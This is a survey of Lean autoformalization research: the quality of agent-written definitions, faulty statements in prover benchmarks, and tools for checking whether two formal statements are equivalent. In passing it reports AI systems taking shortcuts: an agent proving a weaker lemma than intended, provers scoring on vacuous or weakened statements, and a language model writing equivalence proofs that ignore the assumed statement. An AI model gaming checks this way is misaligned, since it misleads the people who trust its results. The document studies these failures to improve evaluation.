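Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, studied how well an AI agent chooses definitions. They wrote a Lean statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, and gave Claude Code the proof from a standard textbook. The agent produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines in nine days. One of the researchers, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code. Agents revised it for two weeks, and the expert reviewed it again.

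The expert considered only one of the agent's 62 new definitions well done. That definition describes the inclusion of a closed set in a space, and the agent probably copied its design from Mathlib's version for open sets. After the first review, the agent made the specific changes to theorem statements that the expert requested, but its definitions did not noticeably improve.

Most of the complaints were about whether the definitions were reusable rather than whether they were correct. Some definitions were too narrow, others duplicated each other, and one shortened what it replaced by only one character. One case is relevant to faithfulness. `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor` is equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and is unrelated to three of the concepts in its name, so anyone who relied on the name would misunderstand every statement containing it.

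None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because Ilin and Nugent wrote its statement using only Mathlib's definitions so that the agent could not make it trivial with its own. The 62 definitions are therefore outside the trusted base. The study covers one project and one reviewer, and the agents date from spring 2026, so 1 in 62 is not a general error rate. The study does suggest a division of labor, since the agent did well when a request had a clear test of completion. "Prove that this equals `sheafSections`" has such a test, unlike "choose a good definition".

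### Does a proof show that the definitions are right?

Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups could not rely on Mathlib alone, because its statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions. Kevin Buzzard, who wrote on Lean's chat forum in December 2025 of having always opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions, nevertheless argues in Xena that the proof itself is by far the best evidence for them. The argument can be set out as follows:

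1. Lean accepted the proof, so the formal statement is true.
2. The classification is true, so a faithful formal statement would be true as well.
3. A mistake in the definitions would probably have made the formal statement false.
4. So the definitions probably contain no such mistake.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is very plausible for some mistakes. Buzzard pointed out in 2024 that one can define a sporadic group by giving permutations that generate it. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements and needs only two permutations of 11 objects. If an agent mistyped one of them, the result would probably be a much larger group, because two randomly chosen permutations of 11 objects usually generate either all permutations or all the even ones. M₁₁ would then be missing from the list, and the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false.

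Other mistakes leave the statement true. Cureton and colleagues state the result in one direction, that every finite simple group belongs to one of the listed kinds. A proof shows that the list omits no finite simple group, but not that it contains only the intended groups.

| Mistake | Effect on the formal statement | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of M₁₁ describes a different group. | false, unless M₁₁ appears elsewhere on the list | yes |
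| "Simple" includes the group with one element. | false, because that group is not on the list | yes |
| "Simple" leaves out some simple groups. | true, but weaker | no |
| The definition of M₁₁ also admits other groups. | true, but possibly weaker | no |
| "Lie type" admits every finite simple group. | true and trivial | no |

Some of these loopholes may not add any group to the list. Suppose the definition of M₁₁ were "any simple group with 7,920 elements". M₁₁ is the only such group, so the list would be the same. But the prover would no longer have to show that there is only one, which is part of the classification.

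Premise 3 is less safe because mistakes are not random. When agents write both the definitions and the proofs, they repair mistakes that block a proof but have no reason to look for mistakes that make it easier. Ilin and Nugent saw a similar tendency in lemmas. Their agent would set out to prove x = y, find this hard, and prove only "if x = 0 then y = 0" because the rest of the proof needed nothing more.

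The length of Axiom's proof is evidence against the worst loopholes. The proof follows the published one, and the agents had to work around a problem in a published argument. If the definition of "Lie type" admitted every group, they could have finished in a few lines if they had noticed. The length is weaker evidence against a small loophole in the definition of one sporadic group, which might shorten only one branch of an enormous proof.

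Tests of the definitions can close this gap. Proving that every group on the list is simple would help, but a definition of "Lie type" as "finite and simple" would pass that test. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight infinite families, and proves in Lean both that each group is simple and how many elements it has, with exceptional cases stated explicitly. Those two facts identify a sporadic group, because no other simple group has the same number of elements. Some groups in the infinite families share their size with others, and Höhn tells these apart by counting classes of elements of order 2.

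These theorems are about Höhn's constructions, not the definitions in Axiom's statement. A Lean proof that the two versions of each group are isomorphic would show that the theorems also hold for Axiom's version, and would test Axiom's definition against a second one. Another 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster, would still need a different check.

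## How often published benchmarks misstate their problems

The contributors to Formal Conjectures now supply proved tests of their definitions, but most benchmarks for provers consist of bare statements without proofs. A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems on which researchers compare AI systems. A prover's pass rate is the share of statements for which it finds a proof that Lean accepts. Auditors have concentrated on five benchmarks:

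| Benchmark | Problems | Origin of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | school mathematics competitions, up to Olympiad level |
| ProofNet | 371 | undergraduate textbook exercises in analysis, algebra and topology |
| FormalMath | 5,560 | a range from Olympiad problems to undergraduate theorems |
| CombiBench | 100 | combinatorics problems |
| ProverBench | 325 | 15 recent American competition problems, the rest from textbooks and tutorials |

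### Four counts for ProofNet

Poiroux and colleagues found 118 faulty entries in ProofNet, 31.8 percent of the benchmark. They went through it three times, each time rereading every statement, searching for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and running a prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They then read the prover's proofs to see whether any relied on a flaw they had missed.

In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 859 statements to test language models as judges. The experts found errors of meaning in 38.5 percent of the ProofNet statements and 16.4 percent of the miniF2F statements. The two benchmarks also contain 859 problems in total, so the percentages should correspond to about 143 and 80 statements.

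*Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest count. They examined 367 of the ProofNet statements with Lean checks of provability, a language-model judge and human review. Of these, 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful without being false, for a total of 204, or 56 percent. Mei and Douglas ran their own checks on the same statements, and expert review confirmed two more defects among the 163 that the audit had passed, one in the translation and one in the source.

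Ammanamanchi and colleagues counted only defects that a program could prove, and their total is far lower:

| Audit of ProofNet | Defective statements | Share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | at most 5 | 1% | automatic proof of the defect |
| Poiroux and colleagues | 118 | 32% | rereading, a prover and counterexample search |
| Chen and colleagues | about 143 | 39% | expert labeling |
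| An and colleagues | 204 | 56% | Lean checks, a language-model judge and human review |

The gap between 5 proven defects and 104 false statements is wide because the automatic checks work best on arithmetic with small numbers, and most of ProofNet is about groups, vector spaces and continuous functions.

### Repairing miniF2F

miniF2F came out in 2021, and users were still finding unprovable theorems in it four years later. In April 2025, the developers of Kimina Prover reported five (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025, *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*).

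In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared all 488 formal statements with their sources. They found discrepancies in more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were unprovable as written because of slips such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function.

The English texts needed repair too. Some lacked a hypothesis or the type of a variable, and some gave a wrong answer. Others gave no answer at all, although the Lean statement contained one. Ospanov and colleagues therefore published two new versions, which differ in how much they tell the prover:

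- In miniF2F-v2s ("simplified"), the English text includes the answer whenever the Lean statement does, so the prover only has to verify it.
- In miniF2F-v2c ("competition"), the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the American AMC contests keep their original wording. The prover has to find the answer or pick it from the multiple choices, and then prove that it is right.

### 4,833 warnings and 398 proven defects

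In the largest audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of all five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 count as proven defects. These counts equal 47 percent and 4 percent of the number of problems, but neither figure is an error rate, and the researchers warn against reading the counts that way.

Most warnings only mark a pattern that often leads to errors. The most common, with 1,518 cases, is division by a denominator that the checker cannot prove is nonzero. The researchers labeled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms. A single statement can also trigger several warnings.

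The total counts many problems more than once. Seven of the 13 versions are of miniF2F. Two of these contain identical statements, split differently into training and test sets, so the same 74 warnings are counted twice. FormalMath's "lite" edition is a subset of the full collection, so its 213 warnings are also counted twice.

Half of the proven defects, 199 of 398, are axioms in ProverBench. A prover can exploit an axiom in a problem file, but the axiom does not necessarily make the problem's statement wrong. One of the researchers' printed examples is the axiom that if a > −1, then −1 < −a/(1 + a). Multiplying both sides by the positive number 1 + a shows that this is true.

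Of the other 199 proven defects, 141 are in the full FormalMath collection, equal to 2.5 percent of its size. This figure is best read as a rough minimum, because the same checks found so few of ProofNet's errors. The tested version of CombiBench has one proven defect, but it already included repairs to the problems about ubiquitous words and the 997 points.

The number of warnings is a poor indicator of a version's quality. The repaired miniF2F-v2c has 193 warnings and 8 proven defects. A November 2023 Lean 4 version of miniF2F, which lacks many later corrections, has 79 warnings and 13 proven defects.

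### Why the counts differ

Auditors of "the same" benchmark may be reading different files. ProofNet's creators wrote it for Lean 3, an older and incompatible version of Lean, and Poiroux and colleagues worked from two Lean 4 conversions. For miniF2F the choice of file can change the problem itself. Two versions of a problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad contain these theorems:

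| Version | Hypothesis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| older Lean version | √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2 | −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8 |
| version by the AI company Harmonic | √(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2 | −1 ≤ x < 1 − √127/32 |

Harmonic's version has an extra square root, so the difference of the two inner roots only has to exceed 1/4, which changes the bound. Both theorems are true, but an auditor who compares the Lean code of one version with the English text of the other will report an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues add that papers often do not say which version of miniF2F they used.

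Auditors also apply different standards of faithfulness. One miniF2F problem defines an operation by a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ for positive integers and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. Harmonic's Lean version contains only the equation 2⁶ + 6² = 100. An auditor who asks whether a proof would settle the problem can accept this version, because the problem uses the definition only to substitute 2 and 6. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list it as an incorrect translation because it omits the operation.

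Cases like this probably explain much of the gap between Chen and colleagues' figure of 16.4 percent for miniF2F and Ospanov and colleagues' "more than half." Ospanov and colleagues judged each statement as a competition entry, so they also counted simplified goals, helpful extra assumptions and answers that were given away. Zhao and colleagues' stricter test of expert-approved statements had a similar effect.

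The counts also depend on effort, because a reader who goes through hundreds of statements once will miss errors that a prover or a second reading exposes. The ProofNet totals have risen with each major human audit, but we cannot tell from them whether the 204 statements include all of the earlier 118. An and colleagues describe judgments of faithfulness as subjective and without consensus. Their figure of 104 false statements is the least open to dispute, because whether a formal statement is false does not depend on a standard of faithfulness.

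When An and colleagues applied their method to six more benchmarks, they found that between 4.8 and 60.0 percent of the statements were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. They attribute this spread mainly to how the benchmarks' creators selected and checked their statements. ProofNet's error rate is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in an unaudited benchmark.

Errors occur in statements from research projects as well as in exercises. Mei and Douglas checked 617 such statements in RLM25. Their experts confirmed defects in 205, a third of the total, and traced 21 of them to the source text. The experts reviewed only statements that the checks had flagged, so there may be more defects.

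### How defects change prover scores

A false statement lowers every prover's score, because nobody can prove it but it still counts as a problem. ProofNet has 104 false statements among its 367, so even a perfect prover could not score above 72 percent. The 16 unprovable problems in miniF2F limit scores to about 97 percent, which matters only for strong provers. When the best systems all score near that limit, a few impossible problems can hide the differences between them.

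A formal statement that is too weak raises scores. One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The standard solution counts the Sylow 13-subgroups. Their number must divide 24 and leave remainder 1 when divided by 13, so there is only one, which must be normal. The Lean version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print does not require p to be prime or to divide 312. A prover can choose p = 1, for which the subgroup contains only the identity and is trivially normal, and get credit without using Sylow's theorems.

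Vacuous statements raise scores in the same way. A FormalMath problem concerns numbers a₁, a₂, ... such that, for every positive n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version also imposes the condition for n = 0, which implies 0 = 1, because Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, making the sum 0, while 2⁰ is 1.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the effect of impossible problems directly. They took 20 unprovable statements from four benchmarks, corrected them by hand and gave two provers both versions:

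| Prover | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The provers could only score zero on the original problems, which were impossible to prove. Their gains on the corrected versions are small because most of those problems were still too hard for these two small models from 2025. A stronger prover would have gained more, so impossible problems lower the scores of strong provers more than those of weak ones.

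The researchers also compared ProofNet with ProofNet#, the corrected edition by Poiroux and colleagues. Repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested. The two kinds of defect push scores in opposite directions and their effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that a benchmark is sound.

Ospanov and colleagues observed both effects in miniF2F. After the repairs, provers did worse on problems that had been greatly simplified and better on those that had been unprovable. The team also tested the whole process, from English text to finished proof. Kimina's translation model had up to 128 attempts at each problem, and human experts kept the first translation that compiled and was faithful to the benchmark's text. The 7B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 then had 32 attempts to prove it. The team scored the results in two ways:

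| Version of miniF2F (test half) | Every accepted proof counts | Proofs of greatly simplified problems do not count |
|---|---|---|
| original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| v2s | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| v2c | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original benchmark, 28 percentage points of the first score came from proofs of problems much easier than the competition problems. On v2s, the gap between the two scores shrinks to under 5 points. The first score falls with each repaired version because the problems become harder. The second score, which is based on comparing the proved theorem with the original problem, rises because the repaired texts describe the problems more accurately.

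Defects also distort tests of autoformalization. Many of these tests count a translation as correct if it is equivalent to the benchmark's Lean statement. If that statement is wrong, the test rejects faithful translations and accepts ones that make the same mistake. An and colleagues found that this makes good and bad translators look more alike than they are.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue that published pass rates on miniF2F and on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, mix up three questions: whether the proof is genuine, whether the statement matches the problem and whether the problem is vacuous. Their tool inspects the axioms, looks for banned tactics, tries to refute the statement and scores how well it matches the English text. Separate results for each check would be more informative than one number, because only some of these faults raise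 the pass rate.

### Which corrected versions exist

When Poiroux sought advice on Lean's public chat forum in November 2024 about releasing the corrected ProofNet, Rute replied that miniF2F "has the same problems" and called the Lean benchmarks "a big mess". Several repaired versions are now available, but none has fully replaced its original:

| Benchmark | Corrected version | Proven defects that automatic checks still found |
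|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | ProofNet# | 1 |
| ProofNet | ProofNet-Verified, from the *Ground False* audit | not in the 13-version audit |
| miniF2F | v2s and v2c | 8 in each |
| miniF2F | Harmonic's version | 0 |
| CombiBench | the current release on Hugging Face | 1 |

The last column comes from Ammanamanchi and colleagues. A version with a zero there may still be unfaithful. Harmonic's version reduces the problem about a ∗ b to 2⁶ + 6² = 100, which no check for false or vacuous statements would flag.

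ProofNet# keeps the original exercises and changes only the Lean statements. Its Hugging Face page lists 185 exercises for validation and 186 for testing. Counting the differences between ProofNet and ProofNet# would overstate the number of mistakes, because some changes do not correct errors. For example, Mathlib had no definition of perfect sets when ProofNet first appeared, so the original statement of one exercise spelled out the property. ProofNet# uses the definition that Mathlib has since added.

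FormalMath and ProverBench have no comparable new edition, though Ammanamanchi and colleagues have published their checkers and corrected snapshots of the data. They recommend that every benchmark specify its Lean and Mathlib versions and keep axioms out of its problem files.

Yousefzadeh and Cao want benchmark creators to publish a formal proof of every statement. This would have prevented all of the unprovable problems, but not the weak ones, such as the faulty Sylow exercise, which has an easy proof.

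One objection to publishing proofs of benchmark problems is the work involved. Yousefzadeh and Cao estimate that a person who knows Lean could prove everything in miniF2F in several months, and one Olympiad problem from 1985 takes about 1,200 lines. That objection is weaker now that AI systems write far longer proofs in days. Another is that published proofs end up in training data, which is why PutnamBench asks users to keep theirs private. Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that developers should disclose their training data, so that others can tell whether a prover has already seen the answers.

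## Comparing a candidate with a trusted formal statement

Many tests of autoformalization count a machine's translation as correct if it matches the benchmark's reference statement, a Lean statement that people have already accepted as faithful. Requiring an exact match, as Comparator does when auditors use it to check submitted proofs, would reject most correct translations, because two people who formalize the same sentence rarely write the same code. These tests therefore need a looser rule for deciding whether a differently written candidate makes the same claim as the reference.

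The choice of rule affects training as well as scores. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, point out that a translator trained on an evaluator's verdicts learns to write unfaithful statements if the evaluator accepts them, and that rejecting valid rewordings hinders the translator's training.

### Why text is a poor guide

The statements `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` and `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` contain exactly the same symbols, but the first is the conclusion of the extreme value theorem and the second is trivial. By contrast, `Even (card G)` and `card G % 2 = 0` both mean that the group G has an even number of elements, though they look different.

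Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, measured how often correct translations match the reference text. Four Lean experts judged machine translations that compiled, and accepted 122 of the 205 from miniF2F and 49 of the 93 from ProofNet. Apart from spacing, only 14 of the accepted miniF2F translations were identical to the reference, and none of the accepted ProofNet translations were.

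A common alternative is BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Even at its best-performing threshold, 22 of the 101 miniF2F translations that passed were wrong.

### Definitional equality is too strict

Lean counts two expressions as the same, or definitionally equal, if it can turn them into the same expression by computing, unfolding definitions and renaming bound variables. The kernel uses this relation to check that a proof has the right type. The statements 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 are definitionally equal because Lean computes the sum, but as Li and colleagues point out, x + y = z and y + x = z are not.

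The relation depends on how the library happens to define things. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, give the example of a natural number n, for which n + 0 is definitionally equal to n but 0 + n is not. Lean defines addition by two rules that look at the second number:

- n + 0 is n.
- n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1.

The first rule turns n + 0 into n. Neither rule applies to 0 + n, because n is a variable that could be either 0 or a successor. Showing that 0 + n = n takes a proof by induction, which definitional equality does not include.

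In the experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, a test based on definitional equality recognized 44 of the 122 correct miniF2F translations and only 3 of the 49 from ProofNet. It also accepted two incorrect translations. In one of these, the reference theorem is about the irreducibility of a particular polynomial, while the candidate is about the irreducibility of `wilsons_poly`, an undeclared name. Lean treated the name as a variable, so the candidate means that every integer polynomial is irreducible. When the test checked whether the two theorems were equal, Lean filled in the variable with the reference's polynomial, and the check succeeded. The fault is in the test, since the two complete statements are not definitionally equal.

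### Provable equivalence is too loose

Two statements are provably equivalent if each can be proved from the other using the library. For example, x + y = z is equivalent to y + x = z because Mathlib proves that addition is commutative. Unrelated statements can also be provably equivalent, such as "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", an example from Li and colleagues. To prove that the first implies the second, one can ignore the assumption and cite Mathlib's theorem about √2, and the converse can be proved the same way.

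A stronger prover makes this worse. The test accepts a pair whenever the prover can prove both statements separately, so each additional theorem it can prove adds new false matches. Now that Fermat's Last Theorem has a Lean proof, a prover that can cite it can prove the theorem equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. If the reference is a true theorem, a prover that could prove every true statement would accept every true candidate. The test would then reject false candidates but miss those that are true but too weak, which are the hardest misformalizations to notice.

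A useful test must exclude arguments that prove the second statement without using the first. The methods below try to express this condition in a form that a program can check.

### BEq and BEq+: restricting the proof

BEq, the method of Liu, Zheng and colleagues, limits the tools a prover may use. It works as follows:

1. Write the reference as a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, so that later proofs can cite it.
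2. State the candidate below it and run `exact?`, a tactic that searches for one known theorem that settles the goal.
3. If that fails, have a language model write short proofs using only eleven basic tactics. These can apply a theorem, split a goal into parts or rewrite with an equation.
4. Discard any proof that does not mention the reference by name.
5. Swap the two statements and repeat. Accept the candidate only if both directions succeed.

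One example is the theorem that a finite group with an even number of elements has a non-identity element that is its own inverse. The reference assumes `Even (card G)`, and the candidate assumes that the number of elements leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. BEq proves the candidate by using a library theorem to show that the number is even, then applying the reference.

The precision of such a method is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, so the accepted-error rate is 100 percent minus the precision. Recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the method accepts. On 200 pairs labeled by experts, BEq had a precision of 100 percent and classified 90.5 percent of them correctly, so all 19 of its errors were rejections of equivalent pairs.

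BEq+, by Poiroux and colleagues, replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies, so it always gives the same verdict and runs on an ordinary processor. In each direction it tries three:

1. Run `exact?`, and accept the result only if it uses the assumed statement.
2. Match the goal's conclusion against the conclusion of the assumed statement. Then use automatic tactics to prove whatever differences remain, including the hypotheses of the assumed statement.
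3. Prove the conclusion of the assumed statement as an intermediate step, and try to derive the goal from it.

ProofNetVerif, a dataset built to test the method, contains 3,752 machine translations of ProofNet exercises, each with a reference statement and a human label. People judged 1,142 of the translations faithful. BEq+ reached a precision of 98.0 percent and a recall of 48.3 percent. Using only the first strategy raised precision to 100 percent but lowered recall to 30.9 percent.

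Recall fell as statements got longer, from 62.5 percent when the reference had fewer than 115 characters to 29.6 percent when it had more than 165. Longer statements have more clauses, and the proof can fail at each one.

A method that misses half of the correct translations can still rank translation systems. Across 65 combinations of model and technique, the share of translations that BEq+ accepted had a correlation of 0.97 with the share that people accepted, compared with 0.66 for the share that compiled. But the BEq+ scores are far too low. For the best system in the study, BEq+ accepted 23.4 percent of translations, while people accepted 45.1 percent.

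### How false acceptances still arise

Limiting the tactics does not stop a proof from ignoring the statement it is supposed to use. One ProofNetVerif reference comes from Rudin's analysis textbook and says that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighborhoods. The candidate says that if two closed sets have an empty intersection, they are disjoint. This is trivial, because the hypothesis and the conclusion mean the same thing. BEq+ accepts the pair, as Li and colleagues show:

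| Assumed | To be proved | What the proof does |
|---|---|---|
| reference | candidate | It shows that the sets are disjoint so that it can apply the reference, obtains the neighborhoods, and concludes from them that the sets are disjoint. |
| candidate | reference | It takes disjointness from the reference's own hypothesis, then cites Mathlib's version of the theorem about neighborhoods. |

In the first direction, the proof reached its goal before it used the reference. In the second, the commands name the candidate, but Lean found a shorter route, and the finished proof does not contain the candidate. Checking for a name in the text of a proof cannot detect either problem.

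Poiroux and colleagues report a similar case. The reference says that if an integer a divides an integer b among the Gaussian integers (numbers x + yi, where x and y are integers), then a divides b among the ordinary integers. The candidate says that if a divides b, then a divides b.

### SemantEq: restricting the steps

Li and colleagues begin with the steps that may connect two statements, and only then consider how to find a proof. Their relation, SemantEq, allows four kinds:

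| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| logical rearrangement | reorders or regroups the parts of a statement without adding or removing any | "A and B" becomes "B and A" |
| bridge rewriting | replaces one side of a library equation, or of an "if and only if" theorem, with the other | x + y becomes y + x |
| change of variables | adds a variable, or fills in a "for every" variable | "P(x) for every x" becomes "P(0)" |
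| structural weakening | removes content, for example by dropping part of a conclusion or adding a hypothesis | "A and B" becomes "A" |

A bridge is a library theorem whose conclusion is an equation or an "if and only if". Rearrangements and bridges can be reversed, but the other two kinds of step can lose information. So two statements are SemantEq only if one chain of steps leads from the first to the second and another leads back.

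A problem from the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how a chain works. It asks for a proof that the average of 90 numbers a₁, ..., a₉₀, defined using sines, equals cot 1°. The reference multiplies the sum by 1/90, while the candidate divides each term by 90:

1. Start with (1/90) · (a₁ + ... + a₉₀) = cot 1°.
2. The bridge (1/a) · b = b/a gives (a₁ + ... + a₉₀)/90 = cot 1°.
3. The bridge that distributes division over a sum gives a₁/90 + ... + a₉₀/90 = cot 1°.

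The same steps also work in reverse. Neither bridge involves sines or cotangents, and the chain would be valid even if the identity were false. A direct proof of the candidate would have to establish the identity.

Li and colleagues prove that chains without bridges connect strictly fewer statements than provable equivalence does. They have no such guarantee for chains with bridges. Some bridges have hypotheses, and if the library may be used to prove them, a bridge could in principle connect any two statements that can be proved equivalent using the library. The definition also assumes that Mathlib's equations and "if and only if" theorems relate different ways of saying the same thing, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

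Their programs therefore add further checks. They inspect the proof term, the explicit proof that the kernel checks. SemantEq-Eval, which searches for chains without a language model, applies four checks to each direction:

- Before searching, it tests whether it can prove some part of the goal that the assumed statement does not contain. If so, it rejects the direction. This excludes a candidate that adds "and 2 + 2 = 4" to the reference.
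- It allows only the assumed statement, rules of logic, bridges and a few basic facts in the proof term.
- It rejects proofs that derive a contradiction and then conclude the goal from it.
- It repeats the successful steps without the assumed statement, and rejects the proof if they still work.

To test the checks, the researchers assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs. They took 50 from ProofNetVerif, including all ten that BEq+ wrongly accepts in its test portion, and wrote the other 50 so that both sides would be easy to prove:

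| Difference between the statements | Pairs | Accepted by BEq+ | Accepted by SemantEq-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| one adds a claim | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| they are different theorems about the same objects | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| one is an unrelated true fact | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| one has contradictory hypotheses | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| various, from ProofNetVerif | 50 | 10 | 0 |

SemantEq-Eval accepted 35 of the 100 with all four checks switched off, so restricting the search is not enough. BEq+ accepted 54, but this is not an estimate of its usual error rate, because the set was built around the known weakness of BEq+.

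### Results on ProofNetVerif

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,303 pairs from the test portion of ProofNetVerif. They also reviewed pairs that the benchmark labels equivalent and changed 102 of those labels to non-equivalent. The results under both sets of labels are:

| Labels | Method | Precision | Recall | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| published | SemantEq-Eval | 100% | 51.4% | 0 |
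| published | BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% | 8 |
| revised | SemantEq-Eval | 100% | 65.6% | 0 |
| revised | BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% | 10 |

The precision is the more convincing result. SemantEq-Eval accepted 242 pairs without an error under the published labels, which its developers did not choose. The true error rate could still be about 1 percent, and the researchers know of one wrong acceptance in the other portion of the benchmark. In that pair, the candidate adds an ordering that its conclusion never uses.

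The recall of 65.6 percent should be read more cautiously. SemantEq-Eval accepts the same 242 pairs under both sets of labels, so its recall rose only because fewer pairs now count as equivalent. Of the 102 changed labels, 88 were reviewed because the researchers' own programs had failed to show that the pair was equivalent. People made every final decision, but they mostly looked at pairs whose removal from the equivalent set would raise recall. BEq+ gained almost as much from the revision, so the comparison between the methods is sound.

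Giving SemantEq-Eval more computing time hardly helps. It takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop, and in a related test, 8.9 times as much processor time added at most three pairs to the 266 it had already accepted. Many of the pairs it misses need a proof that constructs a new object or establishes an equation that Mathlib lacks, and the search can do neither.

### Letting a language model write the proofs

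A language model can prove each statement from the other, but it can also prove the two separately. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 511 pairs, of which 407 were equivalent and 104 were not under the revised labels. It tried to prove both directions for each pair under four different prompts. Under two of these, one asking for the shortest proof by any means and the other requiring only correctness, its proofs compiled in both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. An evaluator that checked only whether the proofs compile would have accepted all of these pairs.

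In one of these pairs, the reference states that the center of a product of two groups is isomorphic to the product of their centers, while the candidate states that the two are equal as sets. To prove the candidate, the model unpacked the isomorphism but never used it, and instead cited Mathlib's theorem that the sets are equal.

A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, checks proofs like this one and accepts a direction only if every part of the proof makes substantive use of the assumed statement. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt. With the best prompt, which told the model to derive each statement from the other, it accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81.1 percent). SemantEq-Eval accepted 266 of the same 407 pairs, and BEq+ accepted 245.

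The zero is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the 104 pairs were reviewed partly because this audit had not accepted both directions, so it was bound to reject them here. If the audit had wrongly accepted a pair, this selection process would not have flagged the pair's label for review. A separate screen of the labels by a language model reduces this problem but does not remove it. The experiment does show that when a capable model is free to choose its proof method, having proofs of both directions that compile is poor evidence of equivalence.

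The audit's standard is also stricter than some users would want. Problem 1 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions on the positive real numbers that satisfy an equation and a limit condition. In the reference, the functions' type makes their values positive. The candidate uses all real numbers and lists positivity among the conditions that characterize the solutions. A handwritten Lean proof shows that the two are equivalent, but Li and colleagues still count them as non-equivalent because the candidate also states that the solution is positive and the reference does not. When they made positivity a hypothesis instead, the audit accepted both directions. Someone who only wants to know whether the code expresses the Olympiad problem could reasonably accept all three versions.

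### Scores based on structure

GTED, the method of Liu, Zhu and colleagues, does not use proofs. It turns each statement into a tree, with operators such as + and ≤ at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends. It then finds the cheapest series of edits that turns one tree into the other. The similarity score is

1 − (cost of the edits) / (number of nodes in the larger tree),

and GTED accepts a candidate whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Renaming a variable consistently can count as a cheap edit.

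| Method | Precision, miniF2F | Recall, miniF2F | Precision, ProofNet | Recall, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78% | 65% | 72% | 69% |
| definitional equality | 100% | 36% | 60% | 6% |
| BEq | 98% | 47% | 100% | 16% |
| GTED | 89% | 58% | 76% | 63% |

GTED classified 145 of the 205 miniF2F translations correctly, and BLEU classified 140. On ProofNet, each classified 65 of 93 correctly. GTED's advantage on miniF2F is small, and these figures use the threshold that worked best for each method on the same data. GTED stays accurate over a wider range of thresholds, which makes it easier to use in practice.

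About a quarter of the ProofNet translations that GTED accepted were wrong. Such errors are hard to avoid with a score based on structure, because changing one symbol in a long statement can reverse its meaning but counts as only one edit. GTED also penalizes y + x for differing from x + y. Its developers suggest adding low-weight edits for equations such as x + y = y + x, which would bring GTED closer to SemantEq's bridges.

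BEq wrongly accepted only one miniF2F translation, and even that error is debatable. The candidate expresses the same claim as the reference, that 239 + 174 + 83 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 10, but it also declares three natural-number variables that it never uses. The experts marked it wrong because unused variables can confuse readers.

*ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that a score can show how close two statements are even when a proof attempt fails. Its successor to GTED also uses trees and comes with 1,247 expert-labeled pairs of statements. A graded score can help an author choose which rejected candidate to repair first, but it is not a reason to accept one.

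### Where comparison stops working

A failed proof search does not show that two statements differ. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) used language models to translate miniF2F statements into Lean from three other proof assistants. Of the 322 translations that compiled, 174 passed a version of BEq with fixed tactics. The other 148 include both translations that changed the meaning and faithful ones that the search was too weak to prove equivalent. The test cannot tell these apart, so counting all 148 as unfaithful would overstate the error rate. To show that a candidate is not equivalent to a true reference, someone has to disprove the candidate or read it.

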